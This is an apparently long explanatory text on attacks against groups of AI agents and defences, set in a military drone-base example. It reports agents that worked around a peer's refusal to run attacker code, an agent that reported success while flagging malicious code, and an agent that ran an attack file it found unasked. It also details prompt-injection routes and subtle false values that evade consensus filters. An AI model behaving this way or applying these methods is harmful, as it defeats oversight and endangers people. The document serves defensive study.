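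An attack drone then approaches through the sector S3 has left. S3 would have detected it at 3,000 metres, but S4 detects it at 1,200. The drone flies at 40 metres per second, so the base has 30 seconds to respond instead of 75.

The summary left out the source of the false claim. The authentication tag proves that the document agent wrote the summary, but not where the agent got its information. Triedman and colleagues describe this as laundering, in which the attacker's request comes out as the output of a trusted agent. A person reading the log afterwards would see a reasonable order based on a reasonable summary, and would have to check the original post to find anything wrong.

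### "If every agent refuses harmful requests, the group is safe"

Developers already train models to refuse harmful requests, so it is tempting to think that a group built from well-trained models needs little else. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The group does harm only when a member carries out a harmful request.
2. The member can tell from what it receives that the request is harmful.
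3. A member that recognises a harmful request refuses it.
4. When one member refuses, the rest of the group does not achieve the same result another way.

The conclusion follows if all four premises are true, but S3's flight north is a counterexample to the first. Flying north is normal for a patrol drone, and it caused harm only because an attack drone was approaching from elsewhere. The base would still lose 45 seconds even if S3 refused every harmful request it received.

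The argument could hold if each agent were expected to refuse any order that would help an enemy, given everything happening at the base. But S3 would then need the patrol plan, the source of the summary and the positions of the other drones before it could accept an order. Giving it this information would defeat much of the purpose of dividing up the work and expose S3 directly to the planted post.

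Agents don't reliably refuse requests, even ones they recognise as harmful. *TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on groups of language-model agents, reports that agents often complied with openly malicious tasks. One agent, told to erase every quiz record, noted that the request might be malicious and went ahead anyway. Better training of individual models might fix this, but it is less clear that it can stop a group from working around a refusal, as happened in some of the experiments by Triedman and colleagues.

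### Groups that worked around a refusal

The experiments used AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building groups of agents. In the main test, a user asked the group to look at a web page that an attacker controlled. The page led the group to download a file, and fake error messages made it seem that the group had to run code to view the content. The attack succeeded if the group tried to run a program that would give the attacker remote control of the computer. The researchers intercepted the program in a laboratory and attacked no live services.

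They tried three styles of error message and two wordings of the user's request, and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 60 runs per pairing of a model with an orchestrator. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash, though the Gemini models did not work with Crew AI. The table gives the share of runs in which the attack succeeded.

| Framework and orchestrator | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
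|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One (orchestrator with a task ledger) | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector (orchestrator without a ledger) | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin (fixed order) | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| Crew AI, default | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested |
| MetaGPT, Data Interpreter | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

The paper reports average success rates across models of 45% to 64%, depending on the orchestrator. For AutoGen, those averages are lower than a plain mean of the per-model figures, so they are best treated as approximate. Three injection templates from earlier research succeeded in at most 1% of runs wherever the researchers tried them. This suggests that the older templates were badly suited to agent groups, but it doesn't show that all injections designed for single models would fail.

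The GPT-4o results are the fairest test of the argument about refusals. A group running on GPT-4o refused 72% of direct user requests to execute malicious code and never executed it. When the request arrived through a web page, however, the group executed the attacker's code in 58% to 90% of runs. Groups running on Gemini models never refused the direct request and carried it out in roughly 40% of runs, so their results are little help in judging whether refusals protect a group.

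In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the malicious program. The file-reading agent then wrote its own version, with a comment warning that it was dangerous and that nobody should execute it, and a third agent executed it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and put warnings in the code, but reported success to the orchestrator, which told it to run the program. Triedman and colleagues describe individual cases and don't give a rate, but even one case shows that a refusal by one agent doesn't necessarily stop the group.

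The orchestrator in those Crew AI runs responded sensibly to the information it had. It had received the coding agent's report of success, and the warning was in a place it apparently did not take into account. An agent that refuses also has to tell the coordinating agent that it refused and why, and the coordinating agent has to treat the refusal as a reason to stop. Otherwise a refusal looks like any other failed step, which these systems are built to work around.

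In Round-Robin, agents take turns in a fixed order, so the attacker can't change who goes next. The attack still succeeded in 60% to 100% of runs, because each agent could see part of what the others had done and acted on it. Preventing the coordinating agent from choosing who goes next is therefore not enough if the attacker can still influence what each agent does on its turn.

Success rates also varied with how the attack arrived. Against MetaGPT, the web version succeeded in 45% of runs on average, but a malicious local file succeeded in only 3%. AutoGen's averages were 67% to 77% for the local file, but about 20% when one web page contained both the false message and the program. A screenshot of the attack page, with no text for software to extract, succeeded in 27% to 36% of AutoGen runs. Attempts to steal personal data through Crew AI had success rates from 3% to 65%.

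In one AutoGen run, the agent group finished describing a harmless file, then explored the folder without being asked, found an attack file and ran it. A coordinating agent that searches widely for useful intelligence could find a planted document in the same way.

These 2024 models are several generations old, and the researchers left the frameworks close to their default settings. The agents could also run any code. The coordinating agent at the base can only do what the permission service allows, so an attacker who hijacked it could send drones to the wrong place but could not launch an interceptor without the commander. This limit doesn't depend on the model refusing.

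### Trusting a member because of its label

A coordinating agent trusts some reports more than others, and an attacker can exploit that too. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, September 2026) tested how a coordinating agent responds to labels identifying its sub-agents. The labels showed a sub-agent's model, its tier (a top model or a cheaper one), or whether it came from the same model family as the coordinating agent.

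The orchestrator could not change any files itself and had to work through four sub-agents. One had a private goal that made its advice risky, while the other three served the user. The researchers took 30 scenarios from AgentCanary, an existing security benchmark, such as a poisoned add-on or a web page with planted instructions. They built 63 tasks around each scenario, 1,890 in all. They used eight models from the GPT, Kimi, GLM and Minimax families, under three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools and sub-agents). This gave 16 systems and 27,826 valid runs.

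In one run, the user wanted to free up disk space with an installed cleaning tool, but the tool was poisoned and deleted every cache directory. False labels presented an outside sub-agent as a member of the orchestrator's own family, and it got the job of running the tool, while the real family member only inspected the tool. Another sub-agent checked the work after the deletion, and the task still ended as a success.

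The orchestrator obtained the risky sub-agent's response in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were truthful and in 74.6% when they were reversed. Reversing the labels had a much smaller effect on the final action, which the risky response governed in 18.1% of tasks with truthful labels and 25.3% with reversed ones. Some of the difference may not be due to the labels, because the set of models behind them also changes in the examples the paper prints.

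When another sub-agent's evidence contradicted the risky response, the orchestrator still acted on that response in an average of 72.0% of cases, with a range of 48.0% to 100%. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, a frontier model of 2026, was 48.6% under one harness and 55.4% under another. These percentages cover only the runs where a contradiction arose, which may have been a small part of the data. The paper lists only 760 runs in which the risky sub-agent kept its authority after a contradiction. Another model scored the runs, and its scores matched those of human experts in 92.7% of the 96 runs they checked for this failure.

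Asking more sub-agents helped only partly. When the orchestrator had to consult all four, it adopted unsafe advice in 33.5% of the relevant tasks, down from 63.8% when it could choose how many to ask. But the requirement took only five percentage points off the share of tasks in which the risk spread. When some response recommended a dangerous action, a safer one was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in 25.0%. When all four were consulted and the orchestrator had contradicting evidence, the risk spread in 13.4% of tasks if it corrected course before its first action, and in 56.5% if it did so afterwards.

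If two image-analysis agents at the base disagree about S3's picture, and one is labelled as belonging to the coordinating agent's own model family and the other as an outside product, the coordinating agent may favour the familiar one even when the other has better evidence. Proving that the labels are genuine doesn't solve this, because the coordinating agent may still give too much weight to who is speaking. When Mao and colleagues tried this with one model, Minimax-M3, the average severity of the final harm rose under all three harnesses, from 17.6 to 24.1 on a 100-point scale in the worst case, though it barely moved under one of the others.

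### From text to robot commands

All of these experiments involved software working on files and web pages. With a robot, something must also turn the model's text into a command the machine can carry out. This extra step could hinder an attacker, whose text must still have its intended effect after the translation.

*When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) tested this in August 2026 with up to three simulated household robots in a kitchen. GPT-4o-mini planned the work, chose each robot's action and judged whether tasks were complete. A separate program matched the model's free text to commands the simulator accepted. The attacker could add text to the task instructions or to what one robot observed, as if the robot had read a sign on the wall. The study covered 252 runs, with only five for most attack conditions, so its percentages are rough.

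The translation step blocked almost none of the attacker's actions that the model attempted. In the single-robot tests, the share of the attacker's actions attempted was on average only two percentage points higher than the share that succeeded. The simulator rejected one attempted action because a physical condition wasn't met, such as the robot holding the object or being within reach. The step can block impossible commands, but breaking a mug is possible, and the program had no rule about whether the robot should do it.

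The attack was less effective when the goal took more steps. When the planted text was in a robot's observations, the model completed an average of 63% of a goal that required two simple actions, but 15% of one that required four in the right order. The researchers attribute the drop to the model losing track of a longer sequence when only the part that chose actions had read the text; the translation was not responsible. This limit would do little to protect the base, since moving S3 away takes one order. An attacker may also need only to stop the robot from finishing its real task. Text claiming that the fridge was leaking did this in all ten runs, even though the robot mostly failed to carry out the alternative it was given.

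The two-robot tests used robots called Alice and Bob. When the researchers planted text only in Alice's observations, Bob carried out some of the attacker's actions in all five runs, but Alice never did when they planted it only in Bob's. By default, one call to the model chose both robots' actions, and Alice's observations came first, so the model had read the planted text before it wrote Bob's command. The model tended to give the destructive work to Bob and keep Alice on the real task. In 13 of the 30 attacked multi-robot runs, the team completed both the real task and the attacker's goal, so a supervisor who checked only whether the food had reached the fridge would have noticed nothing wrong.

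This only partly resembles S3's errand, because the model controlling Bob received the planted text even though Bob's own camera never captured it. A later test is a closer match. Each robot had its own call to the model, but the planner and memory were still shared. The planner still put destructive subtasks on Bob's list in three of five runs, and Bob ignored them every time. Bob's input also contained the original instruction to put the food in the fridge, and the model followed that instruction when the subtasks conflicted with it.

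Nagaraja and colleagues then planted text that presented the destructive action as a way of protecting the food. The text reached the shared memory in all five runs and appeared in Bob's reasoning in four. Bob acted on it in one run, after the real task was finished. This is more encouraging than the results for a single shared call, but S3 might not have the same protection. Bob could compare a strange subtask with a fixed instruction from the user, but a patrol drone has no such instruction if its only task is whatever the coordinating agent last assigned.

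The researchers inserted the text directly rather than having a robot read it through a camera, which would sometimes fail, and the system had no safety filters. They therefore describe their success rates as an upper bound. Two of the robots also performed poorly without any attack, completing the food task in only two of five runs.

### Whether fixed message formats solve the problem

One remedy is to stop agents from sending each other free text. Suppose the document agent can send only a position, one of four object types, one of three confidence levels, and a yes or no on whether the report needs follow-up. For any position there are then 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible messages. Designers can decide what the coordinating agent should do with each one, which they could never do with free text. An attacker also can no longer pass a persuasive paragraph down the chain.

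This is a real gain, and if ordinary software read the fields and assigned the drones, there would be no language model at that step to confuse. But S3's errand still works, because the attacker only needs the document agent to report an object in the north with "follow-up" set to yes, which is one of the 24 valid messages. The document agent is a language model reading an outside post, and the post can influence which of these messages it picks.

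Hardy's billing file is an early example of the same limit. The user typed a valid file name into a field meant for file names. In the label study, the false information was a short label in a fixed position, and changing it affected whom the orchestrator listened to. The kitchen robots received properly formatted commands and broke the mug. In each case, the problem was the value in a correctly formatted input.

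Checking messages one at a time also misses harm that comes from combining them. *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studies attacks in which pieces of text look harmless separately and become harmful only when combined at a compromised agent. That attacker already controls a member of the group, unlike the attacker in this example. But valid reports can also combine to cause harm without a compromised agent. For example, three separate requests for follow-up might send three drones north.

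Fixed formats can also exclude useful information. Armed forces want language models in these groups partly because the models can use information that nobody planned for, such as an observer's remark that the birds have gone quiet. A form with 24 options has no place for that remark. Designers may add a comments field, but if the coordinating agent reads the comments, the attacker can use prose again. Fixed formats therefore limit the attack but do not prevent it. They limit it more if ordinary software, not the document agent, fills in a field showing that the report came from outside.

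## Compromised members and the limits of agreement

A compromised member can disrupt the group even if every message has a fixed format and a valid tag. Suppose the link to the base fails and the drones have to choose a search pattern among themselves, or the base runs two copies of the coordinating agent in case an attack destroys one. The members then have to agree, and a compromised S2 can report one thing to S3 and another to S4. Since about 1980, computer scientists have studied how many such members a group can tolerate. They have exact answers for some decisions, but these rely on assumptions about the other members that language models don't fully meet.

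Here, a liar is a member controlled by an attacker, and it may send anything. An honest member follows the agreed procedure.

### Why three members cannot tolerate one liar

In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease posed the question as a story about generals who have surrounded a city. The generals can communicate only by messenger and must agree on a plan, although some of them may be traitors. Missile defence was one of the intended uses, and the US Ballistic Missile Defense Systems Command helped fund the work. In a later note on the paper, Lamport recalls writing it mainly to give an existing problem a new name. He credits Shostak with the first solution for four members and Pease with the extension to larger groups.

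The problem reduces to one member sending an order to the others. A solution has to meet two conditions:

1. All honest receivers follow the same order.
2. If the sender is honest, every honest receiver follows the order it sent.

Suppose the coordinating agent at the base orders drones S3 and S4 either to go north together or to stay. They need two viewpoints to locate a target, so the worst outcome is that one goes and the other stays. To guard against a false order, each drone tells the other what order it received. The messages carry no signature that a third party could check, so a drone can misreport what the coordinating agent sent.

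Suppose first that the coordinating agent is honest and sends "go" to both S3 and S4, but S4 falsely reports that it received "stay". S3 now has "go" from the coordinating agent and "stay" from S4. The second condition requires S3 to go.

Now suppose that S4 is honest and the coordinating agent is lying. The coordinating agent sends "go" to S3 and "stay" to S4, and S4 reports "stay" to S3. S3 has the same two messages as before, so it must again go. S4 has "stay" from the coordinating agent and "go" from S3, so by the same argument it must stay. The two honest drones act differently, which violates the first condition. A cleverer rule for S3 would not help, because S3 receives the same messages in both cases and cannot tell them apart.

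Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be very suspicious of informal arguments like this one, because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. They cite earlier work for a rigorous proof.

### Four members and the general bound

With one more drone, S1, the group can tolerate one member that sends false messages. The coordinating agent sends its order to S1, S3 and S4, and each drone forwards the order it received to the other two. Each then has three values and follows the majority, or stays if there is none.

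| Liar | What the coordinating agent sends | What the honest drones end up with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | "Go" to all three | S1 and S3 each have "go", "go" and whatever S4 reported | S1 and S3 go |
| Coordinating agent | "Go" to S1 and S3, "stay" to S4 | All three have "go", "go" and "stay" | All three go |

The agreement procedure only prevents the drones from splitting, so when the coordinating agent lies, they still act together but may be following a bad order.

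In general, a group of n members can tolerate f liars only if

n ≥ 3f + 1.

A group needs at least four members to tolerate one liar, seven to tolerate two and ten to tolerate three. The proof that fewer are not enough builds on the result that three members can't tolerate one liar. If a procedure let six members tolerate two liars, three computers could use it by each running the software of two members. An attacker who took over one computer would create two liars, which the procedure could handle, so the three computers would tolerate one compromised computer. That contradicts the three-member result, so the six-member procedure can't exist. The same argument shows that 3f members can't tolerate f liars.

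Tolerating more compromised members requires many more messages. In the original procedure, members relay the order they received, then relay what others reported receiving, and so on. One order takes 9 messages among four members, 156 among seven and 3,609 among ten. Later procedures need far fewer, but a group with 75 seconds and a jammed radio channel still has to allow for the extra traffic.

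Accepting a looser agreement doesn't reduce the share of members that must be loyal. Lamport and colleagues showed that generals who only have to attack within ten minutes of one another still need more than two-thirds of the group to be loyal.

The procedure also assumes that every message arrives correctly, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that members can detect a missing message. Jamming can violate the first assumption. Members may be unable to tell a dead link from a dead or lying drone, so a dead link counts toward the number of faults the group can tolerate. If S2 is lying and the enemy also jams the link between S1 and S3, the group has two faults, which is more than four members can tolerate.

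### What signatures change

The three-member argument depends on S4 being able to misreport the coordinating agent's order. If the coordinating agent signs its orders in a way that everyone can check and nobody else can forge, S3 and S4 can show each other the signed originals. If the coordinating agent lies by signing both "go" and "stay", both drones then have the same two conflicting orders as proof. They can still act alike by applying the same fixed rule, such as staying whenever the orders conflict.

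With signatures, three members can therefore tolerate one liar. Lamport and colleagues prove that a signed procedure works for any number of liars, as long as the honest members can reach one another without going through a liar. (With fewer than two honest members, there is nobody left to agree.)

Each member needs its own key for signing authentication tags, and every other member needs a way to check those tags without being able to produce them. If all members sign with the same key, as in MAVLink version 2, a captured S4 could forge an order from the coordinating agent, and the three-member problem would return.

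A signature, like any authentication tag, can't make a report true. Lamport and colleagues state that a solution to the Byzantine generals problem only ensures that all processors use the same input. They recommend that a missile defence system have redundant radars as well as redundant computers, since agreement among computers cannot correct a faulty radar's readings.

### Agreeing on a number

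Some decisions don't need exact agreement from the start. Drones choosing a patrol speed can each begin with a preferred value and adjust it towards the others' values over several rounds. In the simplest method, each member repeatedly replaces its value with the average of its own and those it receives.

One liar can ruin this. Say S1, S3 and S4 prefer speeds of 10, 12 and 14 metres per second, and S2 sends 100. The average is

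(10 + 12 + 14 + 100) / 4 = 34,

more than twice what any honest drone proposed. If S2 keeps sending 100, the honest drones get closer to 100 with every round. So a single member can choose the group's answer just by refusing to change its own.

LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, describe a simple defence called W-MSR (Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced). The designers choose F, the largest number of liars they want to tolerate. In each round, a member discards the F highest values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the lowest values below its own, then averages what is left, including its own value. Written out, member i's next value is

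xᵢ(t + 1) = Σ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t),

where the sum covers only the values that member i kept, and the weights w are positive and add up to one. With F = 1 and equal weights, the first round goes as follows.

| Drone | Own value | Values received | Values discarded | Values averaged | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 10 | 12, 14, 100 | 100 | 10, 12, 14 | 12 |
| S3 | 12 | 10, 14, 100 | 100 and 10 | 12, 14 | 13 |
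| S4 | 14 | 10, 12, 100 | 100 and 10 | 12, 14 | 13 |

If S2 keeps sending 100, the three honest drones settle at 13 without having to work out which member is lying. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that, with at most F liars, an honest member's value always stays within the range of the honest starting values, here 10 to 14, whatever the shape of the network.

However, the honest drones' average was 12, so S2 moved the result by one even though every drone discarded its value. S2's 100 used up the only discard on the high side, so S4's 14 stayed in the calculation, while S3 and S4 still discarded S1's 10.

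A subtler lie works slightly better. If S2 always sends 14, which an honest drone also proposed, the first round gives 12, 13 and 13.33, and the group settles near 13.17. A check for outliers would pass S2's value. By sending 10 instead, S2 could pull the group down to about 10.83.

An error of about one metre per second in patrol speed hardly matters, but the harm depends on how far apart the honest drones' values were. If they disagreed widely about where a target was, S2 could do much more damage without going outside the range of their estimates. A label such as friendly or hostile has no harmless middle value.

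*Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* (2022) points out that no resilient algorithm, W-MSR included, can guarantee agreement on the true average. It proposes a different update rule that gives up the guarantee of reaching the average but always bounds the error, even where the network doesn't meet W-MSR's requirements.

### Who has to hear from whom

Under the discarding rule, members also throw away honest values, so the honest members may never agree if the network has too few links in the right places.

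LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight members in two groups of four. Each member hears from the three others in its own group and from two members of the other group. The network is well connected, since each member has five of a possible seven links. If F = 2 and one group starts at 10 and the other at 14, each member sees only two values that differ from its own and discards both as extreme. No member ever changes its value, so the groups never agree, even though no member is lying.

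The exact requirement is that the network be (F + 1, F + 1)-robust. This means that for any two groups of members with nobody in common, the members that hear directly from at least F + 1 members outside their own group either include everyone in one of the groups or number at least F + 1 across both. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that W-MSR then brings the honest members to agreement despite up to F liars, and that in any network without this robustness, some combination of starting values and liars prevents agreement.

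That proof covers compromised members that send the same value to all recipients, as a drone on an open broadcast channel must. Over separate links, S2 could send 10 to S1 and 14 to S4. According to *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017), a stronger network property, (2F + 1)-robustness, is sufficient even then. *Resilient Networking in Formation Flying UAVs* (2020) applies W-MSR under that condition to drones in formation, whose links change as they move.

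*Resilient Average Consensus* (2022) cautions that such conditions may be hard to satisfy in practice. Yuan and Ishii (2022) show in *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* that members need fewer links if they also relay values from members further away, though relayed values may arrive late. Designers must also guess F before the mission. If they guess too low, values from the extra compromised members get through, and if they guess too high, the network needs more links than it may have.

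An attacker therefore doesn't always need to compromise a second drone. Jamming a few well-chosen links can leave the network too sparse for the rule to work while S2 is still sending false data.

### Experiments with robot swarms

Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023), in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, cite newer research in which a very small minority of malicious robots disrupted a whole swarm. Swarm researchers had long assumed that large numbers would make a swarm robust because it could keep working after losing some robots, which is reasonable when the robots lost have broken down. Strobel and colleagues tested a defence against malicious robots on real machines.

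In the main test, 24 small wheeled robots drove at random over a floor of black and white tiles and had to estimate what share of the tiles was white. The true answer was 25%, but up to nine of the robots always reported 0%. Robots could communicate only within 10 centimetres, so information spread through chance meetings.

The robots kept a shared ledger on a blockchain, a record that many machines hold and none can secretly change. Each robot had to spend digital tokens to submit an estimate. A program on the ledger compared the estimates and rejected outliers. Robots earned tokens when the program accepted their estimates, while those that sent false estimates gradually ran out and could no longer submit. Every robot also received a small allowance at growing intervals, so that all could take part at the beginning.

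With nine liars, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points. Averaging one report from each robot would have given 25 × 15/24 = 15.6%, an error of about 9.4 points. The researchers ran each condition five times with real robots and 20 times in simulation, with similar results. The defence also worked in further simulations where the liars reported 0% or 100% at random, or any value in between.

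In the experiment by Strobel and colleagues, nine of the 24 robots falsified their estimates. This does not break the 3f + 1 bound, which allows seven faulty members in a group of that size, because the system that maintained the ledger kept working. That system needs a majority of preselected robots to agree on the ledger's contents. Strobel and colleagues chose to study deceitful reports, so their experiment is evidence about those, not about attacks on the ledger itself.

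The lies were also crude. A robot that reported 20% every time would have been much harder to reject than one that reported 0%, for the same reason that 14 was a better lie than 100 in the patrol-speed example. The estimate took longer to settle as the number of lying robots grew, because the swarm had fewer usable reports. Unlike a team surveying a field, the base often can't wait that long.

The same researchers and their colleagues have since applied the approach to robots that build a map or train a model together. In the mapping work, the robots check whether one another's reports are geometrically consistent. This makes false reports harder to sustain, since a false position has to fit what several other robots measured.

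### Teams trained by reinforcement learning

Some teams learn to coordinate through reinforcement learning instead of following a written procedure. The software tries many actions, usually in simulation, and learns to repeat those that earn a reward. Asher, Basak and colleagues (2022) at the US Army Research Laboratory reviewed these methods for military teams and treated disrupting an opponent's coordination as an aim in its own right.

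The main concern in the review is brittleness. Trained teams cope badly when goals, capabilities or teammates differ from those in training, and most simulations keep the make-up of the team fixed. A teammate that begins to lie is one such change. The review also lists vulnerability to adversarially altered data as a shortcoming of current methods.

Some of these teams learn their own way of communicating, using messages that are lists of numbers. W-MSR works on patrol speeds because a speed has a known meaning, and 100 metres per second is clearly too high. But an unusually large number in a learned message might be false, or it might be how the team signals an emergency. Designers can train the team with compromised members present, but the team then learns to resist only the kinds of false message the designers anticipated.

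### Groups of language models with a bad member

A group of language-model agents can meet the 3f + 1 bound and still get no protection from it. *TAMAS*, the benchmark introduced in the previous section, shows this with groups of four agents, the minimum the bound requires to tolerate one compromised member. One type of attack in the benchmark rewrites a single agent's instructions so that it gives wrong or nonsensical answers and sabotages its tools.

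The attack still succeeded in 20% to 70% of runs with AutoGen, depending on the model and on how the agents took turns. Averaged across the ten models, the success rate was between about 44% and 47% for all three ways of organising the group. In almost all the other runs, the group tried to carry out the harmful task and failed, rather than refusing it.

The bound doesn't help here because the agents had different jobs. The legal group, for example, had one agent each for research, case analysis, drafting and compliance. If the research agent reports false findings, the group can't check them by voting, because no other agent has done the same research. The 3f + 1 procedures protect a group in which several members can receive and pass on the same value, and most groups of language-model agents aren't built that way. The base has the same problem when S3 is the only drone close enough to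 detect an aircraft.

*TAMAS* uses "Byzantine" more narrowly than Lamport and colleagues do. Its bad agent is disruptive from the start and does not try to persuade the others.

The benchmark's scoring probably explains why two colluding agents seemed to do less harm than one bad agent. The colluding agents succeeded in 0% to 34% of AutoGen runs, but in several of those runs one agent completed its part of the harmful task and the other didn't, which the benchmark counted as a failed attack.

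### Whether language models can reach agreement at all

Two studies from 2026 gave language-model agents the classical task of agreeing on a number, here between 0 and 50. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) began by testing groups with no liar. The agents had no reason to prefer one number to another. Each round, they proposed a number, gave a reason, and voted on whether to stop. A run succeeded if they all ended on the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

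Only 41.6% of the 600 runs succeeded. The success rate was 67.4% for the larger model, Qwen3-14B, and 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. Groups of 16 succeeded less often than groups of four, at 33.3% against 46.6%. Telling agents that liars might be present lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though there were no liars in the group.

The researchers then added one to four liars to eight honest agents. Success fell sharply with even one liar, mostly because the agents ran out of time. The honest agents rarely settled on a wrong answer. A run ended early only if two-thirds of all agents voted to stop, so when four liars withheld their votes, all eight honest agents had to vote to stop. For a base with 75 seconds, a stalled group may be as bad as a deceived one. Stalling may also have been easier for the liars than deception, since they were told to prevent agreement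 and had to send everyone the same message.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested 15 honest agents running on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, with a growing number of liars added. Under the 3f + 1 bound, 15 honest agents should tolerate up to seven liars, but they often failed with two. Giving them 30 rounds instead of ten did not reliably help.

They then put a filter in front of each agent. Ordinary software sorted the incoming numbers and removed as many from each end as there were liars, before the model saw them. Agreement rose to almost 100%. The filter even worked when the researchers set it for six liars and there were fewer:

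| Liars actually present | Agreement without filter | Agreement with filter set for six liars |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

Each figure comes from only ten runs, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the difference is large and appeared at every setting tested. On a network where not all agents were connected to each other, the filter added little because the agents already agreed most of the time without it.

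These results are consistent with the theory, because the 3f + 1 bound defines when some procedure can succeed, and a prompted language model isn't that procedure. Lamport and colleagues also assume that working computers given the same input produce the same output. Language models break that assumption even without an attacker. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that these models are sensitive to small changes in wording and often misstate their confidence.

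Both studies used small models, and far more capable ones exist, so the failure rates may not apply to a coordinating agent on a headquarters server. They may be more relevant to the drones, since the models aboard the vehicles in Scout AI's demonstration had around 10 billion parameters, between the sizes of the two Qwen models.

The filter succeeded against liars that pushed towards the ends of the range and didn't know about the filter. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a liar inside the honest range could evade it. The study also measured only whether the honest agents agreed, not whether their number was a good one. If the task is just to agree on a number, ordinary software can run all of W-MSR without a language model. Groups need language models for choices such as a search plan, but the filter can't be applied to plans because it discards the highest and lowest values, and plans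 can't be sorted that way.

Jo (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, avoids this problem by turning answers into scores. Several agents each write an answer, other agents grade all the answers independently, and a robust method combines the grades so that a few dishonest graders can't decide the result. Jo reports that the system tolerates dishonest agents and picks better answers than designs with a leader. The grades are numbers, so the theory applies again. But each grader must first read the answers, including any written by a dishonest agent.

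### When honest members can be persuaded

In the classical theory, a liar can send an honest member false values but can't stop it from following the procedure. An honest member that is a language model might abandon the procedure if the liar's message contains a persuasive enough argument.

*TAMAS* suggests that agents can be persuaded with very little argument. Another of its attacks added a phrase to a harmful request, falsely claiming that the request came from someone in authority, such as an administrator. With one way of organising the agents, this succeeded in 82% of runs on average. Because the claim was in the user's request, not in a message from a fellow agent, this is only indirect evidence about persuasion between members. Berdoz and colleagues cite a closer case, a 2025 experiment by Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic on systems in which several models answer a question and others combine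 the answers. A single deceptive agent cancelled out the benefit of using several models.

The simplest way to keep the 3f + 1 bound is to count a persuaded member as a liar, but f then includes persuaded members as well as those the attacker captured. If S2 persuades S4 to repeat its false claim, two of the four members are sending false values, and the group would need seven members to tolerate them. The designers can't fix f in advance, because it depends on how convincing S2 is.

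Extra rounds of discussion also work differently. In the classical procedures, members need at least f + 1 rounds to reach exact agreement, as Anand and Pappas note, because each round lets them compare what they heard. In a debate, where agents read one another's reasons and then answer again, each round also gives the liar another chance to persuade someone. If S2 has a 10% chance of winning over each of three honest members in a round, and the chances are independent, the probability that it wins over at least one is

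1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

after one round and 1 − 0.9⁹ ≈ 61% after three.

The debate can still help, because an honest agent may have misread an image and another agent's explanation may correct the mistake. One compromise is for every agent to record its own answer before it reads any others. The coordinating agent can then see whether members changed their answers because of new evidence, such as a second image, or only because of a confident message from S2. This helps only if the coordinating agent, or the software around it, checks for this and acts on the result. The orchestrators that Mao and colleagues tested often followed risky advice despite contrary evidence.

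### When members share a model

In the 3f + 1 bound, f is the number of compromised members, however they were compromised. If an attacker has to break into each drone separately, a larger group is harder to corrupt. But four agents that run on the same language model may all misread the same planted text in the same way, so one attack could compromise all four.

Suppose a planted text has a 10% chance of fooling a model. If the members of a group run on different models that fail independently, the chance that the text fools more members than the group can tolerate falls as the group grows. If they all run on one model and fail together, that chance stays at 10% regardless of the group's size.

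| Members | Liars tolerated | Chance of too many liars, independent failures | Chance of too many liars, one shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 5.2% | 10% |
| 7 | 2 | 2.6% | 10% |
| 10 | 3 | 1.3% | 10% |

Real groups will fall somewhere in between. Copies of one model see different inputs and answer with some randomness, so they won't always fail together, and different models may share some weaknesses. The 10% figure is also too optimistic if the attacker can get a copy of the model. Qwen3 and Llama-3.2 are both free to download, so an attacker could test texts on their own copy and send only one that works.

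The consensus experiments don't measure the risk that a single input could compromise several honest agents at once. All the agents in each run used the same model, but the researchers assigned the liars in advance and didn't look for such an input. A group can therefore do well in these experiments and still have a flaw that affects every member.

Using different models makes the attacker's job harder, because one text then has to fool several of them. It also makes the group harder to test and maintain, and it exposes the coordinating agent to the bias towards familiar model families that Mao and colleagues studied. Using different models does not help if the members depend on the same source. Four different models that all read one planted post may give the base four matching answers that all rest on a single report.

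## Corrupting the shared picture

An attacker who can't stop the members of a group from agreeing may still get them to agree on something false. At the base, a captured S2 can put a wrong track on the shared list just by sending reports that the fusion service processes normally.

### How reports become tracks

*Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) describes the standard sequence, in which the service converts all reports to the same coordinates, works out which ones concern the same object, and combines those.

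In the matching step, called association, the service compares the gap between two reports with the size of their errors. In the earlier example, S1 and S2 reported distances 60 metres apart, with likely errors of 30 and 60 metres. The expected error in the gap is √(30² + 60²) ≈ 67 metres, so a 60-metre gap is unsurprising. A typical service might accept any gap up to three times the expected error, here about 200 metres.

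Once a track exists, the service updates it with each new report, usually with a method called a Kalman filter. The filter predicts where the object should be by now, then moves that prediction part of the way towards the report:

new estimate = prediction + K × (report − prediction), with K = P / (P + R).

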